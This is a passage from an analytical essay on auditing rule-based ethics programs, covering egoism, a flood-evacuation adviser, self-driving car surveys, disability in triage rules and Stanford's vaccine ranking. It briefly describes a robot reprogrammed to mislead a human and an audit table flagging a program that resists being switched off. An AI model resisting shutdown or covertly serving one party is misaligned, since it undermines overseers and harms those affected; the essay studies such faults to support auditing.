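A welfare sum that counts only users gives them an advantage. Suppose the flood adviser takes its list of residents from an alarm company's customer records, and only residents of the west wing have subscribed. A trip to the east wing then scores zero, however many people live there, even though no rule mentions subscribers.

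Rule writers usually favor their own moral outlook rather than their own profit. In the pharmacy example, the ethics calculator's recommendation depended on how much weight its author gave to property rights. A pharmacist who had been burgled might well give them more.

### Whose interest F3 protects

F3 protects the vehicle, which has no interests of its own, so the rule serves the vehicle's owner, who is probably also the operator. F3 would be a self-protection rule if the ruleset ran inside a self-driving vehicle, but here the adviser is a program that the coordinator consults.

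Its authors could defend F3 for the sake of other people, since a vehicle lost on this trip cannot fetch anyone on the next. That is a good reason, but it does not appear in the rule. To test it, an auditor can add two facts to the case: nobody else will need the vehicle, and the owner plans to scrap it in the morning. The reason no longer applies, yet on the narrow reading of harm F3 still forbids both trips. If the authors wanted to protect later evacuees, they could write:

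- F3*: Do not risk the vehicle if somebody else is likely to need it, unless keeping it safe would harm a person.

When nobody else is waiting, F3* permits both trips even on the narrow reading, and F2 can determine which one to take. The owner's loss then counts only as part of total welfare.

### Ethical egoism as a formula

Ethical egoism makes self-interest the whole of morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines it as the claim that I morally ought to do something if and only if, and because, doing it maximises my self-interest. Without the "because", which is hard to express in logic, the claim becomes:

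∀i ∀a (Best(i, a) ↔ OB Do(i, a))

In words, for every person i and every option a, i ought to do a exactly when a is the option that best serves i's own interest. The formula contains no names and applies equally to everyone in the same position. Lander University's *Ethical Egoism* distinguishes this universal version from individual egoism, the view that everybody should serve one particular person.

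Suppose Jack and Jill are competing for one job, and each can do something that would secure it. Let j stand for Jack getting the job and k for Jill getting it. If the logic has a single "ought" for everyone, their duties contradict each other:

1. OB j (best for Jack)
2. OB k (best for Jill)
3. k → ¬j (a fixed truth, since there is only one job)
4. OB ¬j (from 2 and 3, by RM)

Lines 1 and 4 violate principle D, that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. The contradiction disappears if each "ought" is labelled with the person it binds, as in OB_Jack j and OB_Jill k, because principle D then applies to each person separately. Jack gets the job in his ideal worlds and Jill gets it in hers, so both formulas are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the egoist's reply that egoism has no neutral ranking of outcomes, so it never implies that both of them should succeed.

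Richmond Campbell published an argument in 1972 that is a problem even for the version with names. Sometimes one person's best option is to prevent another from taking her own best option. Egoism then implies that each ought to take their best option, but they cannot both succeed. Campbell thought it self-evident that two people in the same situation must both be able to do their duty.

*On an Alleged Refutation of Ethical Egoism* (Tilley, 2023) answers Campbell's argument with a counterexample. If Mel climbs a mountain, his mother will give two million dollars to charity. If Nell stops him by stealing his climbing gear, his father, who worries about his safety, will give thirty million. Mel knows that Nell won't do it, so climbing is the best he can do. According to both utilitarians and egoists, Mel ought to climb and Nell ought to stop him. Campbell's argument would therefore refute utilitarianism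 too. Tilley suspects that the argument goes wrong by combining what each person ought to do into a claim about what ought to happen, which amounts to dropping the names from the operators.

Egoism leaves some questions unanswered. Lander University describes an employer who has to choose between Jack and Jill, who are equally qualified, and has no personal stake in the choice. Self-interest favours neither candidate. Egoism would give just as little help to a flood coordinator with no friends or relatives in either wing.

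### Medlin and Kalin

In 1957 the philosopher Brian Medlin argued that nobody could consistently preach universal egoism. Hauptli's (2013) *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"* explains that Medlin took ultimate moral principles to express the speaker's attitudes and encourage them in others. An egoist who tells Tom and Dick that everyone should look after himself alone therefore expresses a wish that Tom come out on top and a wish that Dick do so. He also expresses indifference to both, since each is supposed to disregard the other. This mixture of attitudes cannot guide anyone. Medlin called it inconsistent but not contradictory, because he did not think moral principles were statements of fact.

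John Hospers replied that the egoist need only hope that each of them *tries* to come out on top, as a spectator might at a game. Jesse Kalin, another defender of egoism, separated "ought" from wanting altogether. He defined "Tom ought to put himself first" as meaning that Tom has conclusive reasons to do so, which doesn't imply that the result would be good or that the speaker wants it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that a player can think an opponent would be wise to adopt a certain strategy and still hope the opponent doesn't.

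Kalin's reading answers the charge of inconsistency, but Medlin had also noticed that an egoist who persuades others to be egoists usually makes his own life harder. Lander University replies that the egoist can keep his theory to himself. That keeps him consistent, but it also gives people who write self-serving rules a reason to justify them in other terms, which matters for audits.

A satisfiability check will not detect self-serving rules. Suppose an author replaces F2 with "among the permitted options, recommend the one that earns the operator most". In any list of options, one earns the most or several tie, just as with total welfare, so the new rule introduces no conflict. A self-serving ruleset may even pass more easily than a fair one, because rules that protect several parties can conflict in more ways. An insufficiency check could find the fault, but only if somebody had named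 a concern such as "the operator profits and the residents drown".

The substitution test is more useful here. It has to change who receives the benefit or loss while keeping its size the same:

| Interest | Rule to question | Change to make | Sign of favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's | Self-protection | Endanger another machine, equally useful to people | The program takes risks with that machine that it would not take with itself |
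| Operator's | Keep the service running | Offer the user an equally good rival service | The program still resists switching off |
| User's | Maximise users' welfare | Exchange a user and a bystander | The recommendation follows the user |
| Author's | Weights set by feel | Use weights from people with different lives | The recommendation changes |

An egoist program can pass a careless version of the test. If Jack's adviser favours Jack and Jill's favours Jill, exchanging the two clients shows only that both get the same kind of service. The auditor has to keep the client fixed and exchange the people the advice affects.

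### Morality from long-run self-interest

Some authors try to use self-interest to derive rules that protect others. An article on HackerNoon offers 14 general moral rules for machines on this basis. It argues that people should follow moral rules because they achieve their interests best by common means, and describes morality as giving up short-sighted interests for the greater, long-term interest in cooperation. According to the article, the rules will probably need to be translated into some kind of points system, with programs to calculate terms such as "interests" and "long-run".

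The public goods game, an example in the University of Michigan's *Why and How Should Robots*, illustrates the reasoning. Players pay into a pool, which is multiplied by two or three and divided equally among them. Suppose four players have 10 each and the pool doubles. If all four pay in everything, each ends up with 20. If one keeps her money, the other three contribute 30, which doubles to 60, and each player gets 15. The free rider then has 25 and the others have 15. If nobody pays in, everyone still has 10.

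In a single round, keeping the money is always better for the individual. But if the others stop contributing after a betrayal, the free rider gets 25 + 10 = 35 over two rounds, while steady cooperation would have given her 40. Contributing is therefore in her long-run interest as long as she expects more rounds.

If a fifth person with no money also receives a share, the pool of 80 gives each person 16 instead of 20. The four contributors lose by including him, and he cannot punish them for leaving him out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection to egoism, that the egoist's argument for cooperation applies only to people who can cooperate in return or retaliate. Most people think they have a duty to save a drowning stranger when they easily can, even if neither the stranger nor anyone watching could ever repay or punish them. A bedridden resident with no family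 is in much the same position as the stranger.

Machines pose a further difficulty for the HackerNoon article, which suggests that a machine will probably treat its makers' intentions for it as its own interests. A machine's long-run interest would then be whatever the operator had chosen, and cooperation would serve that interest only if the operator had made the right choice.

Contractarians, who base morality on rules that self-interested people would agree to, have two replies. One is that people should assess rules over a whole life. Everyone starts as a helpless child and many end up needing care, so a rule that protects dependent people works like insurance. This argument covers most residents of a care home, but not people who could never contribute and whose condition the contracting parties know they will never share.

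The other reply, associated with David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), is that people get the full benefits of cooperation only if they really give weight to others, because others avoid dealing with people who only pretend to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts this, because others often cannot see a person's motives or do not care about them, and because someone who sincerely gives weight to others may have to make sacrifices that never benefit them. The reply is stronger for a ruleset than for a person, because an operator can publish the rules. But publication gives the operator a selfish reason to be fair only to people who can take their business elsewhere.

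Gewirth's argument also starts from an agent's own purposes, but it relies on consistency instead of repayment. For that reason, Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, hoped that a formal proof of the argument could restrain future AI systems.

### Living every life in turn

*Computational Morality (Part 1)*, a post on an online forum, gives a self-interested decision-maker reason to help even those who cannot return the help. It asks her to act as if she would have to live the life of every sentient being, one after another. A dictator who murders millions for a life of luxury would then have to live the lives of all his victims too. The decision-maker would have reason to save the drowning stranger even if he could not retaliate, because she would suffer his death herself. Maximising self-interest over all these lives is close to maximising total welfare.

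The author's views about what people deserve are also part of the calculations. In one case, a car must hit either a kind child who has stepped into the road or a group of children who are known to bully him and probably pushed him. The post concludes that, without further information, the car should drive into the bullies. It also holds that someone who tortures animals should suffer as much as the animals did.

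Neither verdict follows from the thought experiment. Someone who had to live all these lives would also live the bullies' and the torturer's, so their suffering would count as much as anyone else's. Punishing them might still prevent greater suffering later, but showing this would require evidence about deterrence rather than a judgement about what they deserve. A reader commented that the post stated a controversial opinion as if it were an empirical fact.

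### A robot with one changed line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how easily a programmer can change whose interest a machine serves. They used two humanoid robots, each 60 centimetres tall, one of which stood in for a human. The floor had two buttons, one right and one wrong, and only the assistant robot knew which was which. About once a second it considered five options: do nothing, go to either button, or point to either button. For each option it predicted where both players would end up, assuming that the human would follow its pointing. It then scored each player's position:

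q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the player's distance from the wrong button. A player standing on it scores about 0.08, and one who is a metre away scores almost 1. The robot then combined the human's score, q_h, and its own, q_r, into the value of the option. The researchers changed only this last step:

| Value of an option | If the human heads for the right button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
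|---|---|---|
| q_h ("ethical") | The robot does nothing | It points to the right button |
| q_r ("egoistic") | It goes to the right button itself | It goes to the right button itself |
| −q_h ("aggressive") | It points to the wrong button | It does nothing |

Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that engineering alone cannot prevent such misuse, because a robot needs the same knowledge of people to help them as to exploit them. They called for regulation and legislation. An auditor who tested the aggressive robot only when the human was already making a mistake would see it do nothing and might think it harmless.

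The "ethical" setting is also biased, since it counts only the human the robot assists. In the story behind the experiment, a robot with X-ray vision helps a woman beat a swindler at a shell game. With the same value function, it would also help her cheat an honest opponent.

### Cars that protect their passengers

People who approve of impartial rules may not want to buy a machine that follows them. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of people in the United States. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, average approval was 23% when the sacrifice would save one pedestrian, and it rose with the number saved.

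In the third survey, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy two kinds of car. The median was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 if no law required cars to minimise deaths and 21 if one did. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevented by delaying the adoption of safer cars. They also cautioned that these were early reactions to a new issue and might not last.

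Later work complicates these findings but does not overturn them. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) reports a virtual driving study that included a condition in which drivers could sacrifice themselves. Participants generally spared the greater number, but they faced no real danger in the simulator and were not asked what they would buy.

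*Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) notes that, in the original surveys, people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that minimised deaths. Cars carry fewer than 1.5 people on average, so people drive alone on most journeys. This suggests a smaller conflict than the family scenario does, although a parent who usually drives alone may still choose a car with the children in mind.

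### Declaring partiality

A system is sometimes right to favour one party. A patient's advocate should press for her patient's liver transplant, point out symptoms that the score leaves out, and appeal if the patient's priority seems too low. She doesn't have to add up what every other patient would gain, because the people who allocate the livers do that.

An impartial person could approve of this role, since very ill patients often cannot argue for themselves. The justification weakens if only some patients have advocates, and it fails if the advocate also decides who gets the liver. The role also does not allow her to falsify another patient's records.

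A ruleset can state the same kind of role and its limits. An adviser that acts for the west wing could keep F1 and replace F2 with three rules:

- P1: This adviser acts for the residents of the west wing.
- P2: Among the permitted options, recommend the one with the most welfare for them.
- P3: Do not misstate or withhold facts about anyone else.

F1 still has priority, so the adviser may not harm someone else to benefit its clients. A carmaker could instead declare a weight k, so that the car counts its passenger as k pedestrians and sacrifices the passenger only to save more than k people. With k = 1 the car minimises deaths, and a larger k gives the passenger an advantage that buyers, pedestrians and regulators can all see. A promise to protect the passenger however many others would die is a lexical priority, which no finite k can match.

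An auditor can then compare the program's behaviour with its declaration. If two residents with the same prospects exchange wings, the west wing adviser's recommendation may change, because P1 declares that it can. If the recommendation also changes when only the vehicle's owner is different, and the effects on the residents are the same, the ruleset favours someone not covered by the declaration.

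The east wing could have its own adviser, and the two advisers would often recommend different trips. Like Jack's and Jill's duties, their recommendations are consistent as long as each is labelled with the party it serves. But the coordinator has only one vehicle, and to decide where to send it she needs a rule like the original F2, which counts the residents of both wings.

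## Who counts: beings that a rule leaves out or ranks low

F2 counts the residents of both wings, but a care home may also contain a visitor, a cat or a resident's guide dog. A moral patient is a being whose interests count in their own right. Authors can make a being disposable in four ways, sometimes without meaning to:

- They leave it outside the domain, so no rule applies to it.
- They class it as property, so its loss matters only as a loss to its owner.
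- They give it a low weight, so small gains to others outweigh large losses to it.
- They let people use it merely as a means, so its death can be part of a plan.

### A guide dog in the flood

Suppose a blind resident of the west wing has a guide dog. The flood ruleset's domain does not include the dog, so the adviser cannot distinguish a trip that takes the dog from one that leaves it in the water.

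Adding the dog to the domain as property would not protect it under F1, because it is not a person, and F4 would permit the coordinator to give it up to protect persons. The vehicle is also property, but it has its own rule. If the dog were alone in the building and nobody else needed the vehicle, F3 would forbid sending the vehicle to fetch the dog, since keeping the vehicle safe would harm no person.

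The dog may get some protection through its owner. If the welfare metric includes her grief and her loss of mobility, F2 favours a trip that takes the dog. An auditor can test whether the dog counts in its own right by supposing that its owner died last week and nobody else is attached to it. If the dog then loses its claim, the rules protected it only for her sake.

The obvious repair is to widen F1 from persons to moral patients:

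∀a ∀x ((Patient(x) ∧ Harms(a, x)) → FORB Do(a))

This change makes the rule much worse on the wide reading, where failing to rescue counts as harm. Suppose there are 40 people in the east wing and only the dog in the west wing. The original F1 allows the trip east, but the new version forbids all three options, just as the original does when a single resident is in the west wing.

The dog needs a more modest rule:

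- F5: It is permissible to risk property to save an animal if no person needs the vehicle.

F5 has to come before F3, or F3 will override it. F2 also has to count the dog's welfare, at least to break ties between options that are equally good for people. With both changes, the coordinator fetches the dog when it is alone and goes to the 40 people when it is not. But the list still allows her to send the dog into the water to test the depth, which F1 forbids doing to a person, even on the narrow reading.

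### The substitution test

In a substitution test, an auditor replaces one being in a case with another and keeps everything else the same. If the recommendation changes, the auditor identifies which difference between the beings caused the change and asks whether it is an acceptable reason.

For example, suppose the authors put F4 ahead of F3, keep the narrow reading of harm and measure welfare in life-years. The east wing has one resident, who can expect to live eight more years. The auditor tries four different occupants of the west wing, each with ten years ahead:

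| Occupant of the west wing | West | East | Recommendation | Fact responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A resident | 10 | 8 | West | More life-years |
| A guide dog | 0 | 8 | East | The dog is outside the domain |
| A disabled resident, with a quality weight of 0.7 | 7 | 8 | East | The weight |
| A resident who arrived last night and has no records | 0 | 8 | East | A missing entry |

Most people would accept the second result, since they would save a person before a dog. But a score of zero gives the dog no weight at all, not just less weight than a person. The auditor should therefore run the case again with the east wing empty, to see whether the rule would still fail to save the dog when there is no person to save.

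Hardly anyone would defend the last result. The program treats the newcomer as absent because nobody has added her to its data, just as the answer set version of F3 treats a harm as absent until somebody adds it. A coordinator who saw only "evacuate the east wing" would have no reason to suspect that the program had left someone out.

The disabled resident is the hardest case. In this example, the weight alone changed the recommendation, and an auditor can ask for a justification. But if her condition really shortened her life expectancy to seven years, she would lose even without the weight. Whether the auditor should hold her life expectancy fixed in the test depends on whether it is a legitimate reason to rank her lower, and the test was supposed to help decide that.

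The test also misses the fourth route. A rule that allows doctors to kill any healthy person whose organs would save five others treats everyone alike, so exchanging people does not change what it allows. To detect such a rule, the auditor needs the test for means from the trolley cases, which removes the victim instead of replacing her.

### Two drafts that put numbers on people

In a note, the ethics calculator's author lists what a later version will probably count towards the value of a life: intrinsic value, the person's positive experiences, social value to others, earning potential, unpaid work, "cuteness/attractiveness", reproductive potential and setting a good example. A potential for theft or violence would count against the person. The author had not yet worked out any weights for these factors.

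Some of these entries can reasonably be defended. In an epidemic, many people would vaccinate a nurse early because she keeps others alive, which is a kind of social value. Attractiveness is harder to defend, and giving it a small weight would not make it harmless. If intrinsic value counts for 1,000 and everything else adds at most 50, two people always outweigh one, but the other entries decide every choice between one person and another. If two residents are otherwise equal, the more attractive one gets the place in the vehicle, however small the weight. A retired resident would also score close to zero on earnings and reproduction, and so rank below most younger adults.

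The same author later drafted an equation for how strongly an artificial conscience should resist killing someone:

w = 1,000,000 × (1 − h × c) / (1 + 9,999 × h)

Here h is how far the person is already in harm's way, from 0 to 1, and c is how far that is the person's own fault. Letting a typical person die has a weight of 1, so if nothing else is at stake, w is the number of blameless people the program would let die before it killed this person to save them.

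| Person | h | c | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blameless, and hard to put in danger | 0.001 | 0 | About 91,000 |
| Blameless, but already in danger | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Reckless or highly distracted | 0.99 | 0.98 | About 3 |
| Acting on a sudden bad intention | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.01 |
| Acting on a planned bad intention | 1 | 0.99999 | 0.001 |
| Trying to end their own life | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The author chose the values for blameworthy people by imagining how many deaths it felt right to allow before killing the blameworthy person. The program would kill a reckless driver to save four pedestrians but not to save three. As a last resort, it would kill someone with a planned bad intention who exposed one other person to a risk of death above 1 in 1,000.

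The proposal handles doubts about guilt well. It averages the weights by their probabilities, so a 50% chance that a suspected attacker is blameless gives a weight of about 45,000. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance gives a weight of about 9, enough to stop the program from killing the suspect to save one person.

The second row is more troubling. Suppose that opening a floodgate would save a town but kill one blameless person. If that person is a care home resident who is already in the river's path but might otherwise survive, the program opens the gate to save 101 people. If the person is on high ground, the program opens it only to save more than 90,000. The author's reason is that people should accept their own bad luck instead of passing it on to others. But the resident isn't passing her bad luck on to anyone, and the people who open the gate are adding to it.

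The last row gives someone trying to end their own life less protection than a murderer. The author intends this, so that the program sacrifices that person before people who want to live. But many people who survive such a crisis later want to live, and at a weight of zero the program could kill someone in that crisis to spare another person a minor injury. An auditor who tested only ordinary values of h and c would miss this.

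The author calls the numbers preliminary, does not expect everyone to share the intuitions behind them, and offers the method as a template that other people can fill in with their own values. Publishing the equation also made these objections possible, whereas a person who ranked people the same way by instinct might never notice doing so.

### Self-driving cars

Official rules more often forbid rankings than provide a way to calculate them. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules that a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry representatives wrote for the German transport minister. When an accident is unavoidable, rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number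 of injuries may be justifiable. People who create traffic risks, such as a car's passengers, must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

The commission based the ban on offsetting partly on a 2006 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The court had held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would degrade them to instruments. This rules out the fourth route for people, but not for animals. Rule 7 requires cars to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. Read literally, it requires a car to hit any number of animals if that prevents even a minor injury to one person.

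Rule 7 mentions animals and property together without ranking them. The commission ranks them only in its commentary, where it says that animals are sentient and that protecting "highly developed" ones should take priority over preventing simple property damage when no person is at risk. A programmer who worked from the 20 rules alone could treat a dog and a fence alike. The commission also admitted that property damage can injure people indirectly, for example if a car hits a tanker and causes an oil spill. It still kept the rule because the rule was feasible and would reduce harm in most cases.

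The commission could not agree about cases where several people are already in danger and the only question is how many to save. It thought it reasonable to choose the option in which the fewest people die, but recommended further study. The flood is such a case, so the German rules would stop the adviser from ranking residents by age but would not settle whether it should decide by the number saved. In August 2017 the German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

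### Ventilators

On 24 March 2020, when American states feared running out of ventilators, a disability group filed a complaint against an Alabama emergency plan from 2010. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that the plan described people with severe intellectual disabilities or advanced dementia, among others, as possibly "poor candidates for ventilator support". That wording forbids nothing, so a program that translated it literally would derive no duty from it. But a doctor with one ventilator and two patients could still take it as a reason to pass over a patient who fit the description.

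Alabama had issued new guidelines in February, but the old criteria were still on state web pages, and it was unclear whether any of them still applied. The US Department of Health and Human Services reported in *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020) that the state had agreed to remove the old criteria. The state also promised that future guidelines would not single out certain disabilities or use fixed age limits. The department closed the case on 8 April without a finding of liability, so it never decided whether the old criteria broke the law.

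Campaigners filed nearly a dozen complaints of this kind. DREDF's *Resolution of Federal Civil Rights Complaint Raises the Bar* (2020), a statement by one of the groups involved, describes the outcome in Tennessee that June. Medical staff could no longer exclude patients because of a diagnosis, or because a disability meant they would need more time or resources to recover. Staff could consider whether a patient was about to die, but not how long she might live if she survived. They also could not take a ventilator that a patient used in daily life and give it to someone else.

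Tennessee also told hospitals to adjust the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, the score they used to set priorities, so that unrelated conditions would not lower a patient's priority. For example, the score includes a test of verbal response. A patient who has never been able to speak does badly on that test, although her lungs might recover as well as anyone's. Nothing in the score refers to disability, so an auditor who only read the rules could easily miss this problem, which a substitution test would expose.

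In May 2024 HHS published a national rule for health services that receive its funding. HHS explains that these services may refuse a treatment that would not work, such as heart surgery that a patient would be extremely unlikely to survive. The rule forbids them to refuse treatment because they expect a disabled patient's quality of life to be poor. It also forbids them to allocate care with a measure that discounts extra years of life because of disability, as the quality weight of 0.7 did in the flood.

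In September 2026 a federal judge struck out that rule's requirement to serve disabled people in the most integrated setting, according to NPR's *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026). The settlement behind that decision did not affect the rest of the rule (National Health Law Program, *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice’s Proposed Resolution*, 2026), so the sections on treatment and on valuing life remain.

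### Stanford's vaccine ranking

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine had 5,000 doses for its first round of Covid-19 vaccinations. It had more than 1,300 residents, who are qualified doctors still in training, and many of them treated Covid patients. Stanford selected only seven of the residents, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020). The chief residents complained that senior staff who had worked from home since March were ahead of them.

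Stanford's leaders at first blamed an algorithm for problems with vaccine distribution. *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) points out that the algorithm was a set of rules written by people, not machine learning. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm* (2020) reports that each employee received a score from 0 to 3.48. The rules favoured staff over 65 or under 25, and most residents are between those ages. Residents also move between units and apparently had no assigned location, which lowered their scores further. Their position was much like that of the newcomer in the flood example, who had no records.

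A substitution test would probably have revealed another fault, which is that the rules seem to have ignored who was exposed to the virus. Ross and Brodwin describe a 68-year-old chief clinician who sees patients remotely. If he swapped duties with a young resident, so that he worked on the Covid ward and she worked from home, their scores would probably stay the same. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have seen the problem by asking staff to enter their details and looking at the resulting list.

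The chief residents said leaders had known of the error three days before vaccinations began. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, declined to comment on that claim but said lists intended for review had gone out as final. Stanford then abandoned the algorithm and asked departments to decide who should go first. Within days, more than 600 residents and fellows (doctors in specialist training) had received the vaccine. The new plan still included age and health but gave more weight to exposure at work.

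One resident, Sharif Vakili, said that a hospital administrator had no greater risk of catching the virus than a supermarket cashier. The cashier had no score at all because the domain contained only Stanford's staff, so no change to the weights could address Vakili's point.

### Animals and artificial minds

The usual argument for counting animals starts from the claim that pain matters because of how it feels, so a dog's pain does not matter less because the dog is not human. An author who thinks people count because they can reason, speak or make agreements might define Person(x) by one of those abilities, but F1 would then exclude residents with advanced dementia who have none of them. Defining Person(x) by species would include every resident but would not explain why species should matter. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought humans need no further reason to give one another special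 consideration. Many people find that convincing when the choice is between a person and a dog, but it does not justify letting the dog drown to save a vehicle from a scratch.

Similarly, if a computer program could suffer, being made of silicon would not be a good reason to ignore it. The draft on artificial conscience assumes that an AI system feels no pain, so it counts damage to the system as a loss of property. The draft still concludes that the system may kill an attacker when the system has no other way to protect itself. But under the draft's own rules, an attacker who threatens only property keeps a full right to life, so the conclusion holds only if losing the system would endanger people. The draft discusses this condition but does not include it in the permission.

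Including more beings is difficult, partly because nobody can measure sentience directly. The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 lists the animals it covers: vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and crabs and their relatives. A ruleset could also use a list, but the list would need revision as evidence changed, and a being missing from it would count for nothing until it was added. It would be safer to let the program report "status unknown" and refer the case to a person.

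Another way to handle uncertainty is to multiply each being's welfare by the probability that it is sentient. Very large groups can then outweigh everything else. Suppose an insect has a 1% chance of being sentient and, if it is, its life counts for a thousandth of a human one (both figures are invented). Ten million insects in a meadow then count for 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 100 people, so the adviser would save the meadow before a home with 40 residents. Programs would make the problem worse, because an owner who wanted more weight in the total could make copies. An owner who wanted to use a program without limits would instead have an incentive to insist that it felt nothing.

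Authors can prevent swamping by giving people lexical priority, as the German commission did, but then harm to any number of animals can't outweigh one person's sprained wrist. They could instead cap the total weight given to animals. Once the cap is reached, however, the deaths of another thousand animals make no difference.

Some duties would also be impossible to fulfil. If a coordinator owed rescue to every sentient creature, then on the wide reading of harm she would wrong thousands of them in any flood, whatever she did. This is a good reason not to give every animal an absolute right to rescue, but it doesn't justify leaving animals out altogether, because a duty not to use them carelessly, or a permission like F5, would require nothing impossible.

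### Does triage have to rank people?

When two patients need the only ventilator, any procedure for choosing between them will put one first, and refusing to choose leaves the ventilator unused. Sehgal made a similar point about vaccines, that giving more weight to the risk of dying ranks younger staff lower, while giving more weight to contact with Covid patients ranks some other group lower. The US health department had just made Alabama withdraw its criteria, but it still encouraged states to adopt clear triage policies.

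This shows that someone has to go first, but not that anyone has to be worth less. A lottery puts people in order without judging them at all. In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek argued that someone who can save either one stranger or five might toss a coin, to give each person an equal chance. In the original flood, with three residents in the west wing and one in the east, three procedures compare as follows:

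| Procedure | Chance for each west resident | Chance for the east resident | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number | 100% | 0% | 3 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| Lottery in proportion to numbers | 75% | 25% | 2.5 |

The coin avoids ranking but saves one fewer life on average. A pure lottery for ventilators could also give one to a patient who would die within hours anyway. That is a strong argument for some ranking by whether the treatment would help, and Tennessee kept "imminence of mortality" for that purpose. Campaigners had objected that longer forecasts rely on speculation and on assumptions about disabled people's lives. Short forecasts can also be wrong, but doctors can check them sooner and have less room for such assumptions.

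The harm done by a low rank also depends on whether there will be another round. Most of Stanford's residents would have been among the first 10,000 to receive the vaccine, and Stanford expected nearly 25,000 doses by the end of the year. Their low rank left them in danger for longer but did not exclude them. A patient who comes second for a ventilator may have no later chance, and the flood adviser has only one trip to offer, so rules for these cases need stronger reasons than rules that only decide who goes first.

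The German commission suggested a possible reason when it said it thought that programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be justifiable if this reduced the risk for every road user equally. Nobody knows before an accident who the victims will be, so everyone would have a reason to accept the rule in advance. This defence doesn't work for a rule that ranks disabled residents lower, since they know beforehand that they will lose. It works for saving the greater number only if the wings are about equally likely to be the fuller one. If the east wing is always smaller, its residents also know that the vehicle will never come to them first, and the home would have to even out the wings before it could ask them to accept the rule.
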